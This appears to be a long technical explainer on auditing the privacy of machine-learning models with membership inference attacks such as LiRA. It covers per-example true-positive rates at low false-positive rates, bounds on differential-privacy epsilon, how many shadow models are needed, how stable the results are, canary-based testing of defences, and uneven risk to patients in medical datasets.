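The difference can matter a great deal. Suppose a photograph's OUT scores average 0 and its IN scores average 3. If the standard deviation is 1 for the OUT scores and 2 for the IN scores, the TPR at 0.1% FPR is 48%. If the two standard deviations are swapped, the TPR is 0.9%.

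In the second arrangement, OUT models often produce high scores, perhaps because the example is a photograph with a lookalike in some of the training sets. A high score is therefore weak evidence of membership. The strongest evidence is a score of exactly 4, where the IN curve is only nine times as high as the OUT curve, so no threshold can give a TPR of more than nine times the FPR. At 0.1% FPR, the attack returns "member" only for scores between about 3.98 and 4.02. A plain cut-off in the upper tail of the OUT curve would do worse, with a TPR of 0.07%, which is below the FPR.

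For the same photograph, low scores are far more informative than high ones. About 31% of its OUT models score below −1, but only about 3 in 100,000 of its IN models do. An attacker could often be confident that the photograph was left out of training, but rarely that it was used.

### Which number to rank by

An auditor who wants to list the most exposed examples has to reduce each one to a single number. Besides the TPR at a fixed FPR and the AUC, there is a simple distance that Carlini and colleagues use:

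d = |μ_in − μ_out| / (σ_in + σ_out).

Suppose the scores follow bell curves and training on the example raises them. At the cut-off where the share of missed members equals the share of false alarms, the TPR is Φ(d). With d = 1, the attack detects 84% of members and has an FPR of 16%.

When every example has equal IN and OUT spreads, all three measures depend only on gap/σ and put the examples in the same order. When the spreads differ, the orders can come apart:

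| Photograph | Gap | σ_in | σ_out | Distance d | AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.91 | 48% |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 14% |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.91 | 0.9% |

The three photographs are tied by distance, and B is narrowly the most exposed by AUC. But an attacker who needs to avoid false alarms would do far better against A and would have almost no success against C. Distance and AUC always give similar results, since a distance of 1 always corresponds to an AUC between 0.84 and 0.92. The TPR at a low FPR can give a very different result from both.

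AUC can also miss a leak that happens only occasionally. Suppose 5% of the models trained on a photograph give it a score that no OUT model reaches, and the other 95% behave like OUT models. The attacker then has a TPR of 5% with no false positives. This is ten times the TPR at 0.1% FPR for the photograph with a gap of 0.5, yet the AUC is only 0.525, compared with 0.64 for that photograph. A bell curve fitted to the IN scores would also obscure the leak, because it summarises them all by one mean and one spread.

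Jälkö and colleagues acknowledge that AUC may overlook low-probability leaks, but they suggest it as a practical alternative because finding the most exposed example by its TPR at a low FPR would take an infeasible number of models. Aerni and colleagues instead want audits to report that TPR for the most vulnerable example. That TPR is a better measure of what a careful attacker can do. With a few hundred models, though, an auditor can't compute it by counting and has to estimate it from the fitted tails, so AUC is the safer choice for a first ranking. Adding σ_in and σ_out to the list would take no extra work and would show which examples resemble A and which resemble C.

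Because distance is an absolute value, it is positive even when training on an example lowers its score, while the AUC formula gives a value below 0.5. An attack that flags low scores can detect such an example too.

### From error rates to epsilon

The limit that differential privacy sets, TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, also works in reverse. A pair of rates that an auditor has measured sets a minimum for ε:

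ε ≥ log((TPR − δ) / FPR).

The photograph with a gap of 3 has a TPR of 46% at 0.1% FPR. If δ is negligible, this implies an ε of at least log(464) = 6.1. For the photograph with a gap of 0.5, the lower bound is 1.6. ε describes the training procedure and must hold for every example, so the most exposed example gives the highest lower bound.

The same reasoning applies to "non-member" verdicts. The share of OUT models for which the attack correctly returns "non-member" replaces the TPR, and the share of IN models for which it wrongly does so replaces the FPR. *Canaries in the Bank*, a 2026 paper on auditing generators of synthetic data, calculates the minimum ε from each kind of verdict and keeps the larger. The two can differ widely. For photograph C, "member" verdicts never imply an ε above log(9) = 2.2, but returning "non-member" for every model that scores below −1 implies an ε of at least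 9.2.

Rates from random halves don't quite match the definition of differential privacy, which compares training with and without one example while all the others stay fixed. Ye and colleagues describe a separate game for that case, in which the challenger uses the same record and the same remaining dataset in every round. The inequality still holds for random halves, because if it is true for every possible set of other examples, it is also true on average over them. Averaging can hide a leak that appears only in particular datasets, so the resulting minimum is still valid but may be too low.

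A differential privacy guarantee also limits the AUC. Under Gaussian differential privacy with parameter μ, an example's IN and OUT models can be no easier to tell apart than two bell curves whose means are μ standard deviations apart. The AUC therefore can't exceed Φ(μ/√2), which is the AUC formula above with μ in place of gap/σ. This limit appears in *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026).

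Knolle and colleagues compared their patients' AUCs with such ceilings. Most stayed below, but with ε = 1 some patients' AUCs exceeded the ceiling. The researchers had expected this because the guarantee covered single records and many patients had contributed several. They recommend guarantees that cover all of a patient's records together.

### Why a fitted curve is not a certificate

Deriving an ε from a fitted curve involves assumptions about scores that nobody has observed. As the cut-off moves further out, the TPR of two bell curves with equal spreads shrinks more slowly than the FPR, so the implied ε grows without limit (as long as δ is zero). Compare bell curves with logistic curves, which look similar but have heavier tails. In both cases the gap is 3 standard deviations:

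| FPR | TPR, bell curves | Implied ε | TPR, logistic curves | Implied ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | 4.3 | 70% | 4.2 |
| 0.1% | 46% | 6.1 | 19% | 5.2 |
| 0.0001% | 4.0% | 10.6 | 0.02% | 5.4 |

Both shapes give an AUC of 0.98. They also nearly agree at an FPR of 1%, where an auditor with 128 OUT models has roughly one score beyond the cut-off to check the assumed shape against. At cut-offs further out, the implied ε depends on which shape the auditor assumed. For the logistic curves it never exceeds 5.44, so an auditor who wrongly fitted bell curves could report an ε of 10.6 for a procedure that has an ε of 5.44.

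Raw counts avoid the assumption about shape but can mislead when they are small. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) considers an attack that correctly identifies one member and raises no false alarms. Dividing by an FPR of zero gives an infinite ε, but one false alarm and one missed member in two more trials could remove that evidence. Auditors therefore replace the measured TPR with the lowest value compatible with the counts at a chosen confidence level, and the FPR with the highest. They usually use the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion.

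Meeting this standard takes many models. Suppose an attack makes no mistakes on 128 IN models and 128 OUT models of the frog. With 95% confidence that both limits hold, the TPR is at least 97.2% and the FPR is at most 2.8%, so the auditor can certify only that ε is at least 3.5. With no mistakes on 10,000 models of each kind, the auditor could certify that ε is at least 7.9. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) notes that high confidence often takes thousands or millions of observations.

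The intervals also assume that each verdict is an independent trial of one fixed test. The rotation in LiRA violates this, because the target model in one round is used to fit the curves in all the others. An auditor who wants a certificate should fit the curves and choose the threshold on one set of models, then count verdicts on another. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) separates its calibration runs from its audit runs for this reason. It also tries many thresholds and widens the intervals because one of them may do well by luck. Picking the worst of 50,000 photographs creates the same problem on a larger scale, since a photograph may look worst by luck, and the simplest remedy is to test the chosen photograph again on new models.

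Some tools report an "empirical epsilon" that doesn't meet this standard. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a software framework for privacy audits, calculates ε at many thresholds with a 95% confidence interval for each, and reports the highest upper bound. This is reasonable as a cautious warning, but a certificate would require the lower bound.

*Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) shows how many models a certificate can require. To check their differentially private training procedure, the researchers designed a dataset on which membership should be as easy as possible to detect, and used a small handwritten-digit classifier that took little compute to train. They excluded the models used to design the attack and calculated a lower bound on ε, with 99.9% confidence, from the remaining 980,000.

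## How many models are needed, and how stable are the estimates?

With 128 OUT models for the frog, the lowest FPR above zero that an auditor can count is 0.8%, and a count of zero doesn't mean that the true FPR is zero. An attack with a true FPR of 2.3% still has a 5% chance of raising no false alarm on 128 models. After a perfect result, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the FPR is below 2.3%. (The limit of 2.8% in the earlier calculation of ε was looser because it had to hold together with a limit on the TPR.)

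### Exact limits for a count

Clopper–Pearson intervals extend this reasoning to any count. Suppose the attack detects a photograph in 6 of its 128 IN models, a measured TPR of 4.7%. The upper limit is 9.9%, the true TPR at which 6 or fewer detections would have a probability of only 2.5%. The lower limit is 1.7%, the true TPR at which 6 or more detections would have that same probability.

The more familiar interval extends two standard errors on either side of the measured rate r, where the standard error for n models is √(r(1 − r)/n). This interval works well when r is near 50%, but for a count of zero the standard error is zero, so the interval has no width. The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is.

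| Detections in 128 IN models | Measured TPR | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 2.8% |
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.02% to 4.3% |
| 6 | 4.7% | 1.7% to 9.9% |
| 64 | 50% | 41% to 59% |
| 128 | 100% | 97.2% to 100% |

So 128 IN models are plenty for telling a photograph with a TPR of 50% from one with a TPR of 5%, but they can't reliably tell 3% from 8%. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of models, which means that halving it takes four times as many. Low FPRs are the most expensive to measure:

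| Aim | Models needed for each example | Total models | Computing time at six minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure a TPR near 50% to within 10 points | 96 IN | 192 | 19 hours |
| Measure it to within 5 points | 384 IN | 768 | 3 days |
| Show that the FPR is below 0.1%, if no false alarm occurs | 3,000 OUT | 6,000 | 25 days |
| See about ten false alarms at an FPR of 0.1% | 10,000 OUT | 20,000 | 83 days |

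The third aim is risky because an attack with a true FPR of 0.05% would raise at least one false alarm on 3,000 models 78% of the time. The fourth requires 20,000 models, as many as Aerni and colleagues trained. Even with ten false alarms in 10,000 models, the confidence interval for the FPR runs from 0.05% to 0.18%.

### What a bell curve buys

Counting uses only which side of the cut-off each score falls on. A fitted bell curve uses the values of all the scores to place the cut-off, even those far from it. For an FPR of 0.1%, the cut-off is the OUT mean plus 3.09 standard deviations. With 128 OUT scores, the estimate of the standard deviation is typically off by about 6%. The last column below gives the range that contains the true FPR for 95% of examples, provided the scores follow a bell curve.

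| Total models | OUT models per example | Upper limit on the FPR from a count of zero | True FPR of a fitted cut-off that aims at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 32 | 8.9% | 0.004% to 1.2% |
| 256 | 128 | 2.3% | 0.02% to 0.4% |
| 1,024 | 512 | 0.6% | 0.05% to 0.2% |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.09% to 0.12% |

With 256 models, the fitted cut-off usually gives an FPR within a factor of about four of the target, at a target too low for counting to reach. Carlini and colleagues say that fitting curves lets them match the attack of Ye and colleagues with 400 times fewer models. That attack sets each example's cut-off by counting its OUT losses, so with N models it can't target an FPR below 1/N. An older attack by Long and colleagues extrapolates from the observed losses using flexible curves called cubic splines, which Carlini and colleagues criticise as inaccurate beyond the range of the data.

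Error in the estimated cut-off causes error in the estimated TPR. The earlier photograph with a gap of 3 standard deviations has a true TPR of 46% at 0.1% FPR. An auditor who estimates each distribution's mean and spread from 128 scores would get a TPR between 29% and 64% in 95% of audits. For the photograph with a gap of 0.5, the true TPR is 0.5% and the range is about 0.08% to 2.1%. So 128 scores per distribution are enough to tell the two photographs apart, but not to estimate either TPR precisely.

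More models reduce these errors, but they don't correct a wrong assumption about the shape of the score distribution. If the OUT scores follow a logistic curve, which has heavier tails than a normal curve, a cut-off set for a 0.1% FPR under the normal assumption has a true FPR of 0.37%, even when the mean and standard deviation are exact. The auditor is unlikely to notice, because at the intended rate only 0.13 of an example's 128 OUT scores should lie beyond that cut-off on average. Jälkö and colleagues warn that a wrong shape can bias estimates from such formulas.

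### Why 64 models can be enough for an attack

Researchers often train far fewer models than these calculations call for, with some justification. Carlini and colleagues varied the number of shadow models on CIFAR-10 and measured LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. The attack weakened quickly as the number dropped below 64, but using more than 64 improved it little.

With fewer than 64 models, the attack worked better when all images shared one IN variance and one OUT variance, while each image kept its own IN and OUT means. With 1,024 models, using a separate pair of variances for each image was slightly better, with a TPR of 8.4% compared with 7.9%.

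Sharing the variance helps because a spread is hard to estimate from a few numbers. With eight models, each image has about four OUT scores, and a standard deviation estimated from four scores can easily be from 0.27 to 1.8 times the true value. If the four scores lie close together, the fitted curve is much too narrow, and a slightly high score then looks like overwhelming evidence of membership. The shared variance is slightly inaccurate for most images but seldom has errors that large.

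Brännvall (2026), in *Exponential-Family Membership Inference*, repeated the comparison on 12 combinations of dataset and model, using 4 to 254 shadow models. The highest TPRs at low FPRs tended to come from attacks that estimate few quantities for each example when there were 8 models, and from those that estimate more, such as LiRA, when there were 254. The order reversed at around 32 to 64 models.

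LiRA's published code switches abruptly from shared to separate variances at 64 models. Brännvall replaces the switch with a gradual blend, which in simplified form is

variance = (w × shared variance + n × own variance) / (w + n),

where n is the number of scores the example has in that group and w is how many scores the shared variance counts for. If w is 10, the shared variance has a weight of 71% when the example has four scores and 7% when it has 128. On average, an attack with blended variances matched or beat LiRA from 16 models upwards. Its advantage was largest near the switch at 64 and disappeared as the number of models grew.

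Attacks stop improving at different numbers of models. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025), which had a pool of 484 shadow models, attacks based on a single score per sequence stopped improving at 32 models, while more elaborate attacks kept improving.

Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues found a case where 256 models were too few for separate variances to outperform shared ones. They trained CIFAR-10 models with stronger measures against overfitting, such as heavier distortion of the training images, which reduced the difference between members and non-members. On these models, LiRA had a TPR of 3.5% at 0.1% FPR with shared variances and 2.7% with separate ones. With similar training on CIFAR-100, separate variances did better, with a TPR of 3.1% compared with 2.4% for shared ones, so an auditor would benefit from trying both.

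These TPRs are all pooled over many examples, so they don't show that 64 models are enough to measure the risk to one example. When LiRA attacks a CIFAR-10 model trained on 25,000 images, it gives one verdict per image, and a TPR of 8.4% means it detected 2,100 images. That rate has a standard error of only about 0.2 points. The errors in the 25,000 pairs of fitted curves also partly cancel, since some images get cut-offs that are too high and others too low.

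For the frog alone, errors don't cancel. With 64 models it has 32 IN models, so a measured TPR of 50% has a standard error of 9 points, and its 32 OUT models are too few to rule out an FPR of 8%. The shadow models are used both to build the attack and to measure its success. Sixty-four may be enough to build an attack of nearly full strength, but measuring how often it succeeds on one example takes many more target models. Jälkö and colleagues say this is why evaluations usually combine scores from many examples.

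### The luckiest of 50,000

The intervals for counts also assume that the auditor chose the example before seeing the results, but auditors usually measure every example and then look at the one with the highest TPR.

Suppose that all 50,000 photographs in a dataset have a true TPR of exactly 5%. With 128 IN models, the attack should detect each photograph 6.4 times on average. It will detect some more often by chance, and the highest count among the 50,000 will be about 19. The auditor would then report a worst-case TPR of 15%, three times the true value. The usual 95% interval for 19 detections runs from about 9% to 22%, which excludes the true 5%.

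One correction is to allow each lower limit an error probability of only one in a million, which keeps the chance of any mistake among 50,000 limits at 5%. The lower limit for the photograph with 19 detections then falls to about 4%, which is correct but not very informative.

The better remedy is to choose examples with one set of models and measure them with another. On 256 new models, the lucky photograph would again have an expected count of 6.4 and would no longer appear risky. If the auditor can't train more models, splitting the existing ones also works, though it leaves only 64 IN models for the measurement.

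Real datasets contain a mixture, which makes the problem harder to spot. Suppose that 100 of the 50,000 photographs have a true TPR of 15% and the rest have 5%. An auditor who lists every photograph with at least 15 detections would get the following:

| | Truly exposed photographs (TPR 15%) | Others (TPR 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| In the dataset | 100 | 49,900 |
| At least 15 detections in the first 128 IN models | 88 | 95 |
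| At least 15 again in 128 new IN models | 77 | Fewer than 1 |

More than half of the photographs on the first list are there by chance. The second test removes nearly all of these, but it also removes 11 exposed photographs. Each photograph's TPR on the new models isn't affected by chance in the first round. If the auditor again keeps only the photographs with high counts, their average TPR will be slightly too high, so it is better to report the second measurement for every photograph on the first list.

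### When the verdict changes but the risk does not

Another way to test an audit is to repeat it and see whether it flags the same examples. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of examples both audits flag divided by the number at least one flags. The index can be low even when every example's risk stays the same.

Suppose 1,000 photographs all have a true TPR of 40%, and two models trained on all of them. The attack detects about 400 in each model. If the verdicts are independent, about 160 photographs are detected in both models and 640 in at least one, so the overlap is 25%. A photograph's TPR is the rate at which the attack detects it across many models trained on it, and each verdict is the result for only one of those models.

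Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, studied a different source of disagreement, the attacker's randomness. For CIFAR-10, they trained a target model on 15,000 images, kept another 15,000 as non-members and gave the attacker a separate 30,000. They then built each of seven attacks six times, changing only the random seed, and set every threshold to give a false positive rate of 10%. They did the same with other datasets and model types.

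The average overlap between two versions of the same attack was below 40%. The exception was the loss attack, which involves no random choices and so always flags the same images. (Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues cite this result as if it came from an FPR of 0.1%, a much stricter setting.)

The target model stayed fixed in this experiment, so each image's score did too, but the attacker's estimate of a normal score changed. Starting all the shadow models from the same initial weights made little difference to the overlap, so most of the disagreement came from how the attacker divided and shuffled the data. LiRA used only 20 shadow models here, but Wang and colleagues found that adding more made its predictions only slightly more consistent.

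The disagreement grew at lower FPRs. At 1%, the repeated versions of most attacks agreed on fewer than 50 of the 15,000 members, and at 0.1%, on fewer than 10.

Different attacks also found different members. For each attack, Wang and colleagues listed the members that at least one of its six versions had detected, then compared the lists between attacks. Most pairs overlapped by less than 40%. When the lists included only members that all six versions had detected, most pairs overlapped by less than 10%.

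An attacker can exploit some of this disagreement. Combining four attacks, and accepting an image as a member if most versions of any one attack did, raised the TPR on CIFAR-10 at 0.1% FPR to 5.6%, compared with 1.0% for the best single version. So an example's TPR depends on the attack, and a low TPR under LiRA doesn't prove that other attacks would fail on the same example.

### Twelve repetitions of a full audit

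Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues ran the whole random-half design 12 times on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, training 256 models in each run with the stronger measures against overfitting. The runs differed only in their random seeds. In each run, every image had 128 IN models and 128 OUT models, and each model served once as the target. An image counted as vulnerable in a run if LiRA correctly detected it in at least one of its 128 IN models.

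| Pooled FPR | Average overlap between two runs | Vulnerable in all 12 runs | Vulnerable in at least one run | Overlap across all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 49.8% | 367 | 4,833 | 7.6% |
| 0.1% | 52.1% | 2,748 | 18,132 | 15.2% |

Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues conclude that a single run can't reliably identify a small, stable set of vulnerable examples. That is right for lists made in this way, but the rule of one detection is responsible for part of the instability. An image can meet it with a very low TPR, and whether it does so in a given run is then largely luck. If each image's true TPR stayed the same in every run and the verdicts were independent, the chances would be:

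| True TPR | Vulnerable in a given run | In all 12 runs | In at least one of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12% | Almost never | 78% |
| 0.5% | 47% | 0.01% | Over 99.9% |
| 2% | 92% | 39% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 99.9% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

Images with a TPR of 0.5% would add to the list of images vulnerable in at least one run, but would hardly ever appear on the list of those vulnerable in all 12. The overlap would therefore be low even though no image's risk had changed.

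Results for stricter rules partly support this explanation. When Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues required at least 10 detections out of 128 at an FPR of 0.1%, the overlap rose from 52% to 73% between two runs and from 15% to 40% across all 12. Requiring one detection and no false alarms instead lowered the overlap between two runs to 17%, and only three images qualified in all 12. An image with a true FPR of 0.1% has an 88% chance of no false alarms in one run, but only a 21% chance of none in 12.

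Counting error can't explain all of the variation between runs. At an FPR of 0.001%, about 150 images per run had at least 64 detections, which is a TPR of 50% or more. Only 17 images reached that level in all 12 runs, while 418 did so at least once. An image with a constant true TPR of 65% would reach it in almost every run, and one with 35% would almost never reach it. Counting error alone would produce such a small overlap only if nearly all of these images had true TPRs between those values.

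More likely, the measured TPRs really do shift between runs, because an error in a fitted curve affects nearly all of an image's 128 verdicts and can raise or lower the whole count. The binomial intervals don't account for this, so they are too narrow for predicting another run's results.

The threshold is another source of instability. Each target model has about 25,000 non-members, so an FPR of 0.001% allows 0.25 false alarms, which in practice means none. The highest-scoring non-member therefore determines the threshold for every image. Across the 12 runs, thresholds typically differed from their median by 40% at an FPR of 0.001%, compared with 12% at 0.1%.

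A real attacker would have to set the threshold using shadow models. When Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues did this with an intended FPR of 0.001%, the FPR on the target models averaged 0.033% and varied greatly between models.

### Rankings hold up better

The same 12 runs give more consistent results when each image gets a score instead of a yes or no. For each image, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues took the median of log Λ over its IN models and subtracted the median over its OUT models. The rank correlation of these scores between two runs, computed over all the images, averaged 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order.

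| Images with the highest scores | Average overlap between two runs | Overlap across all 12 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% (50 images) | 36% | 4% |
| Top 1% (500 images) | 50% | 12% |
| Top 10% (5,000 images) | 72% | 34% |

Two random lists of 500 images would overlap by about 0.5%, so an overlap of 50% reflects a real difference in risk. Most of the images that the runs disagree on also rank close to the cut-off. Of the images in the top 1% in one run but not in another, about 70% were still in the top 3% in the other run, and about 90% were in the top 6%. An auditor who wants to protect the most exposed 1% could therefore protect the top 6% from a single run and miss few of them.

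The exact order at the top is much less dependable. Four different images came first in at least one of the 12 runs. One came first three times and had an average score of 45.8 across all the runs, but its median was only 9.3, because its scores were far higher in a few runs than in most of the others.

A rank correlation can't show whether a TPR of 30% in one run will be 30% in the next. An auditor can check this without training more models by splitting the 256 models into two sets of 128, fitting the curves and counting the verdicts separately in each, and comparing the two TPRs for every example. With 64 IN models in each set, the difference between two estimates of a 50% TPR has a standard deviation of about 9 points from counting error alone. If the differences are much larger than that, the binomial intervals are too narrow. The test is slightly pessimistic because each half has fewer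 scores for fitting its curves than the full set.

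## How unevenly is privacy risk spread across examples?

Aerni and colleagues trained 20,000 CIFAR-10 models, enough to measure each photograph's TPR with unusually small counting errors. At an FPR of 0.1%, the attack had a TPR of 99.9% on the most exposed photograph and about 4% over the whole dataset.

### One table of scores, counted in two ways

Aerni and colleagues put every photograph in exactly half of the training sets. They picked 64 models at random as shadow models, used them to fit LiRA's curves, and attacked the other 19,936. This gave them a table of almost a billion scores, with one row per target model and one column per photograph.

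The population figure comes from analyzing one row at a time, with a threshold that falsely flags 0.1% of the photographs the model had not trained on. At that threshold, the attack flagged about 4% of the model's training photographs, averaged over all rows. The per-example figures come from analyzing one column at a time, with a separate threshold for each photograph. Both analyses used the same attack and the same scores, so the difference between 4% and 99.9% comes entirely from how the scores were grouped.

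The highest of 50,000 estimates is usually an overestimate, but the error here is small. A TPR of 99.9% means that the attack missed the photograph in about 10 of nearly 10,000 models. Even a lower confidence limit with a one-in-a-million chance of error is above 99.5%. The FPR is less certain because it is estimated from about ten false alarms.

The TPRs fall quickly from the highest values. When Aerni and colleagues pooled the scores of the 500 most exposed photographs (1% of the dataset), the TPR at 0.1% FPR was 63%.

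A pooled TPR limits how many examples can be highly exposed. Every photograph is in the same number of training sets, so the pooled rate is the average of the photographs' detection rates. If the average is 4%, the attack can detect at most 8% of the photographs in half or more of the models trained on them, because a larger share would push the average above 4%. But the average doesn't limit how exposed any single photograph can be.

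### Name and shame

Aerni and colleagues give an extreme example of this, a deliberately useless training procedure that they call "name and shame". It outputs 1 if the record of one person, chosen in advance, is in the training data, and 0 otherwise. The output always reveals whether that person is a member and contains no information about anyone else.

Suppose an auditor tests this procedure on 50,000 records, half of them members. An attacker can only guess for 49,999 of the records, and so flags members and non-members among them at the same rate. The named person adds at most one correct detection among 25,000 members, and only in the half of the runs that include them, so on average the pooled TPR can exceed the FPR by at most 1/50,000. At an FPR of 0.1%, the pooled TPR is at most 0.102%. This looks like excellent privacy, even though the TPR is 100% and the FPR is zero for the named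 person.

The procedure cannot satisfy any meaningful differential privacy guarantee. Differential privacy requires TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, so an FPR of 0 and a TPR of 1 would require δ = 1, and every procedure satisfies the guarantee when δ = 1.

The procedure also looks more private as the dataset grows, and the same dilution affects ordinary models. Suppose an attack always detects 100 exposed members and flags every other member at the false alarm rate of 0.1%:

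| Members tested | Members flagged | Pooled TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 101 | 10.1% |
| 25,000 | 125 | 0.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,100 | 0.11% |

The 100 exposed people are no safer in the last row than in the first. (The table assumes that the extra records don't change the model's behavior on the original ones, which would be false if some extra records closely resembled the originals.) A developer could therefore lower a reported TPR by adding records that were never at risk. Similarly, a difference in pooled TPR between two datasets may only reflect how many easy examples each contains.

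### Testing with inserted examples

Training 20,000 models for every defence to measure its most exposed example would be impractical. Measuring at an FPR of 0.1% requires thousands of verdicts on non-members, but these can come from many models, many examples or a mixture. Aerni and colleagues therefore used 64 models and 500 specially chosen examples, called canaries. Each canary is in exactly half of the training sets, and the other 49,500 photographs are in all of them. Using each model once as the target gives 16,000 verdicts on non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to 16 false alarms.

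The verdicts are pooled over the canaries, so the result describes the worst case only if all the canaries are about as exposed as the worst example. Using 500 random photographs as canaries would again give a TPR near 4%, while using the 500 most exposed gives 63%. Aerni and colleagues gave 500 photographs random wrong labels, and the attack did almost as well on them as on the single most exposed photograph. These canaries don't protect each other, because a model can't work out one random label from the others. Five hundred pictures of boats on land would protect each other, because the model would learn from them that boats can be on land.

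They used this method to test several defences that come without a formal guarantee:

- RelaxLoss stops the training loss from falling below a set level.
- DFKD uses a model trained on the real photographs to generate artificial ones, and trains the released model only on those.
- SELENA trains the released model to copy predictions for each photograph from models that did not train on it.
- HAMP changes the training and also replaces the model's confidence values with random ones that keep the classes in the same order.

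For comparison, they also used DP-SGD, the standard method of differentially private training, which limits each example's influence on every training step and adds noise. They added so little noise that ε was above 100 million, too high for a meaningful privacy guarantee in practice.

| Training method | Accuracy | TPR on ordinary photographs | TPR on canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95% | 13.4% | 100% |
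| RelaxLoss | 89% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| DFKD | 92% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| SELENA | 93% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| HAMP | 88% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| DP-SGD with little noise | 91% | 2.2% | 9.5% |

All TPRs are at an FPR of 0.1%. The 13.4% isn't comparable with the earlier 4%, since these models train on nearly all the data instead of half.

DFKD has the lowest TPR on ordinary photographs but one of the highest on canaries. RelaxLoss and DP-SGD look equally good on ordinary photographs, but the attack detects canaries almost eight times as often under RelaxLoss as under DP-SGD. For RelaxLoss, DFKD and SELENA, both columns come from LiRA, so the choice of examples explains the whole difference between the columns. For HAMP, some of the difference comes from a better attack that ignores the scrambled confidence values and uses only the predicted labels. That attack also nearly tripled the TPR on ordinary photographs.

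The results depend on how well the auditor guesses which examples a defence handles worst. Against SELENA, the attack's TPR was only 13.8% with plain mislabelled canaries, but 52.7% when each mislabelled photograph had a correctly labelled copy that could also be in the training data. A low TPR on canaries may therefore just mean that the auditor picked the wrong ones. A high TPR shows that a defence fails on a certain kind of example, but the dataset may not contain any examples of that kind. CIFAR-10 does contain mislabelled photographs, and Aerni and colleagues also found that it has near-identical pairs with different labels.

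### From photographs to patients

In an audit published in *Nature* in June 2026, Knolle and colleagues looked for the same pattern among patients in seven medical datasets. These include a set of 21,799 electrocardiograms and a set of 377,110 chest radiographs, according to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*. Earlier studies had measured only the average risk and found that attacks did no better than chance.

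*Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (Technical University of Munich, 2026) describes an audit in which attacks failed on a large proportion of the data but could link some patients to a model with almost 100% certainty. Knolle and colleagues measure each patient's risk by AUC, but how alarming a near-perfect AUC is depends on how many false positives the attacker will accept. If the IN and OUT scores are normally distributed with equal spreads, an AUC of 0.99 corresponds to a TPR of 58% at 0.1% FPR, and an AUC of 0.999 corresponds to a TPR of 90% at the same FPR.

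Ntumba, writing for Imperial College London, whose researchers took part in the audit, reports that the number of patients at high risk also grew as the models became larger and more complex. A smaller experiment by Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, shows how much the choice of model can matter. They took three existing image models that turn a chest X-ray into a list of numbers, left them unchanged, and trained only a small classifier on top, either linear or a neural network with 512 hidden units. For each combination of image model and classifier type, they trained 200 classifiers on random halves of 10,500 patients from CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. Like Knolle and colleagues, they gave each patient the highest AUC among that patient's records.

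| Image model | Patients with an AUC of at least 0.9, linear classifier | Patients with an AUC of at least 0.9, neural network |
|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 0.0% | 2.9% |
| DINOv2 | 0.6% | 28.3% |
| RAD-DINO | 1.4% | 59.6% |

The neural networks were no better at diagnosis than the linear classifiers. Training length also affected privacy risk. With RAD-DINO, training for 5 passes through the data instead of 30 cut the share of patients above 0.9 from 59.3% to 2.9% without changing diagnostic performance.

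Chance doesn't explain these figures, because when Askari and Golnari assigned membership at random, so that there was nothing to detect, 99% of patients had an AUC below about 0.61. RAD-DINO may be a special case, since its developers had already trained it on CheXpert images. On a second X-ray dataset, the share for RAD-DINO with a neural network was 16.8%.

So high risk isn't always confined to a small minority. On the same collection of X-rays, the share of patients at high risk ranged from almost none to more than half. The threshold also matters, because an AUC of 0.9 indicates much weaker exposure than the near-perfect cases in the *Nature* audit. If the two score distributions are bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.9 corresponds to a TPR of only 10% at 0.1% FPR.

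Training on a patient's records can affect that patient even when nobody attacks the model. A follow-up study, *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026), trained 200 models, each on the older records of a random half of the patients, and then tested them on the patients' later records. Whether a model had trained on a patient's older records made little difference to most predictions, but it changed some probabilities by more than 70 percentage points. Models trained on a patient's older records were more likely to miss a condition the patient had developed since.

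This effect was also uneven and varied with the type of model. On emergency department records, training on a patient significantly changed a random forest's predictions for 93.5% of the training records and 2.25% of the later records. For logistic regression, the shares were 0.77% and 0.04%. A significant change can be very small, so the 93.5% doesn't mean an attacker could reliably detect nearly every record.

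### Differences between groups

The patients most at risk in the *Nature* audit came disproportionately from small groups in the data. The publisher's press release (Nature Asia, *Health sciences*, 2026) lists people with rare diseases, people from a minority racial group or socioeconomic status, and people of the less common gender in a dataset. Knolle told Physics World that such patients tend to be over-represented in the top 1% of risk.

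A group can be heavily over-represented among the patients at highest risk even when most of its members are at low risk. Suppose a group makes up 2% of all patients but 6% of the 1% at highest risk. Its members are then three times as likely as the average patient to be in that top 1%, but 97% of them are not in it.

Small groups can also appear to be at risk when the model leaks nothing. Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks* with a training procedure that returns the same classifier whatever the data. No attack on such a classifier can beat guessing, so any apparent success is measurement error. They measured success as advantage, which is twice the attack's accuracy minus one, so guessing scores zero.

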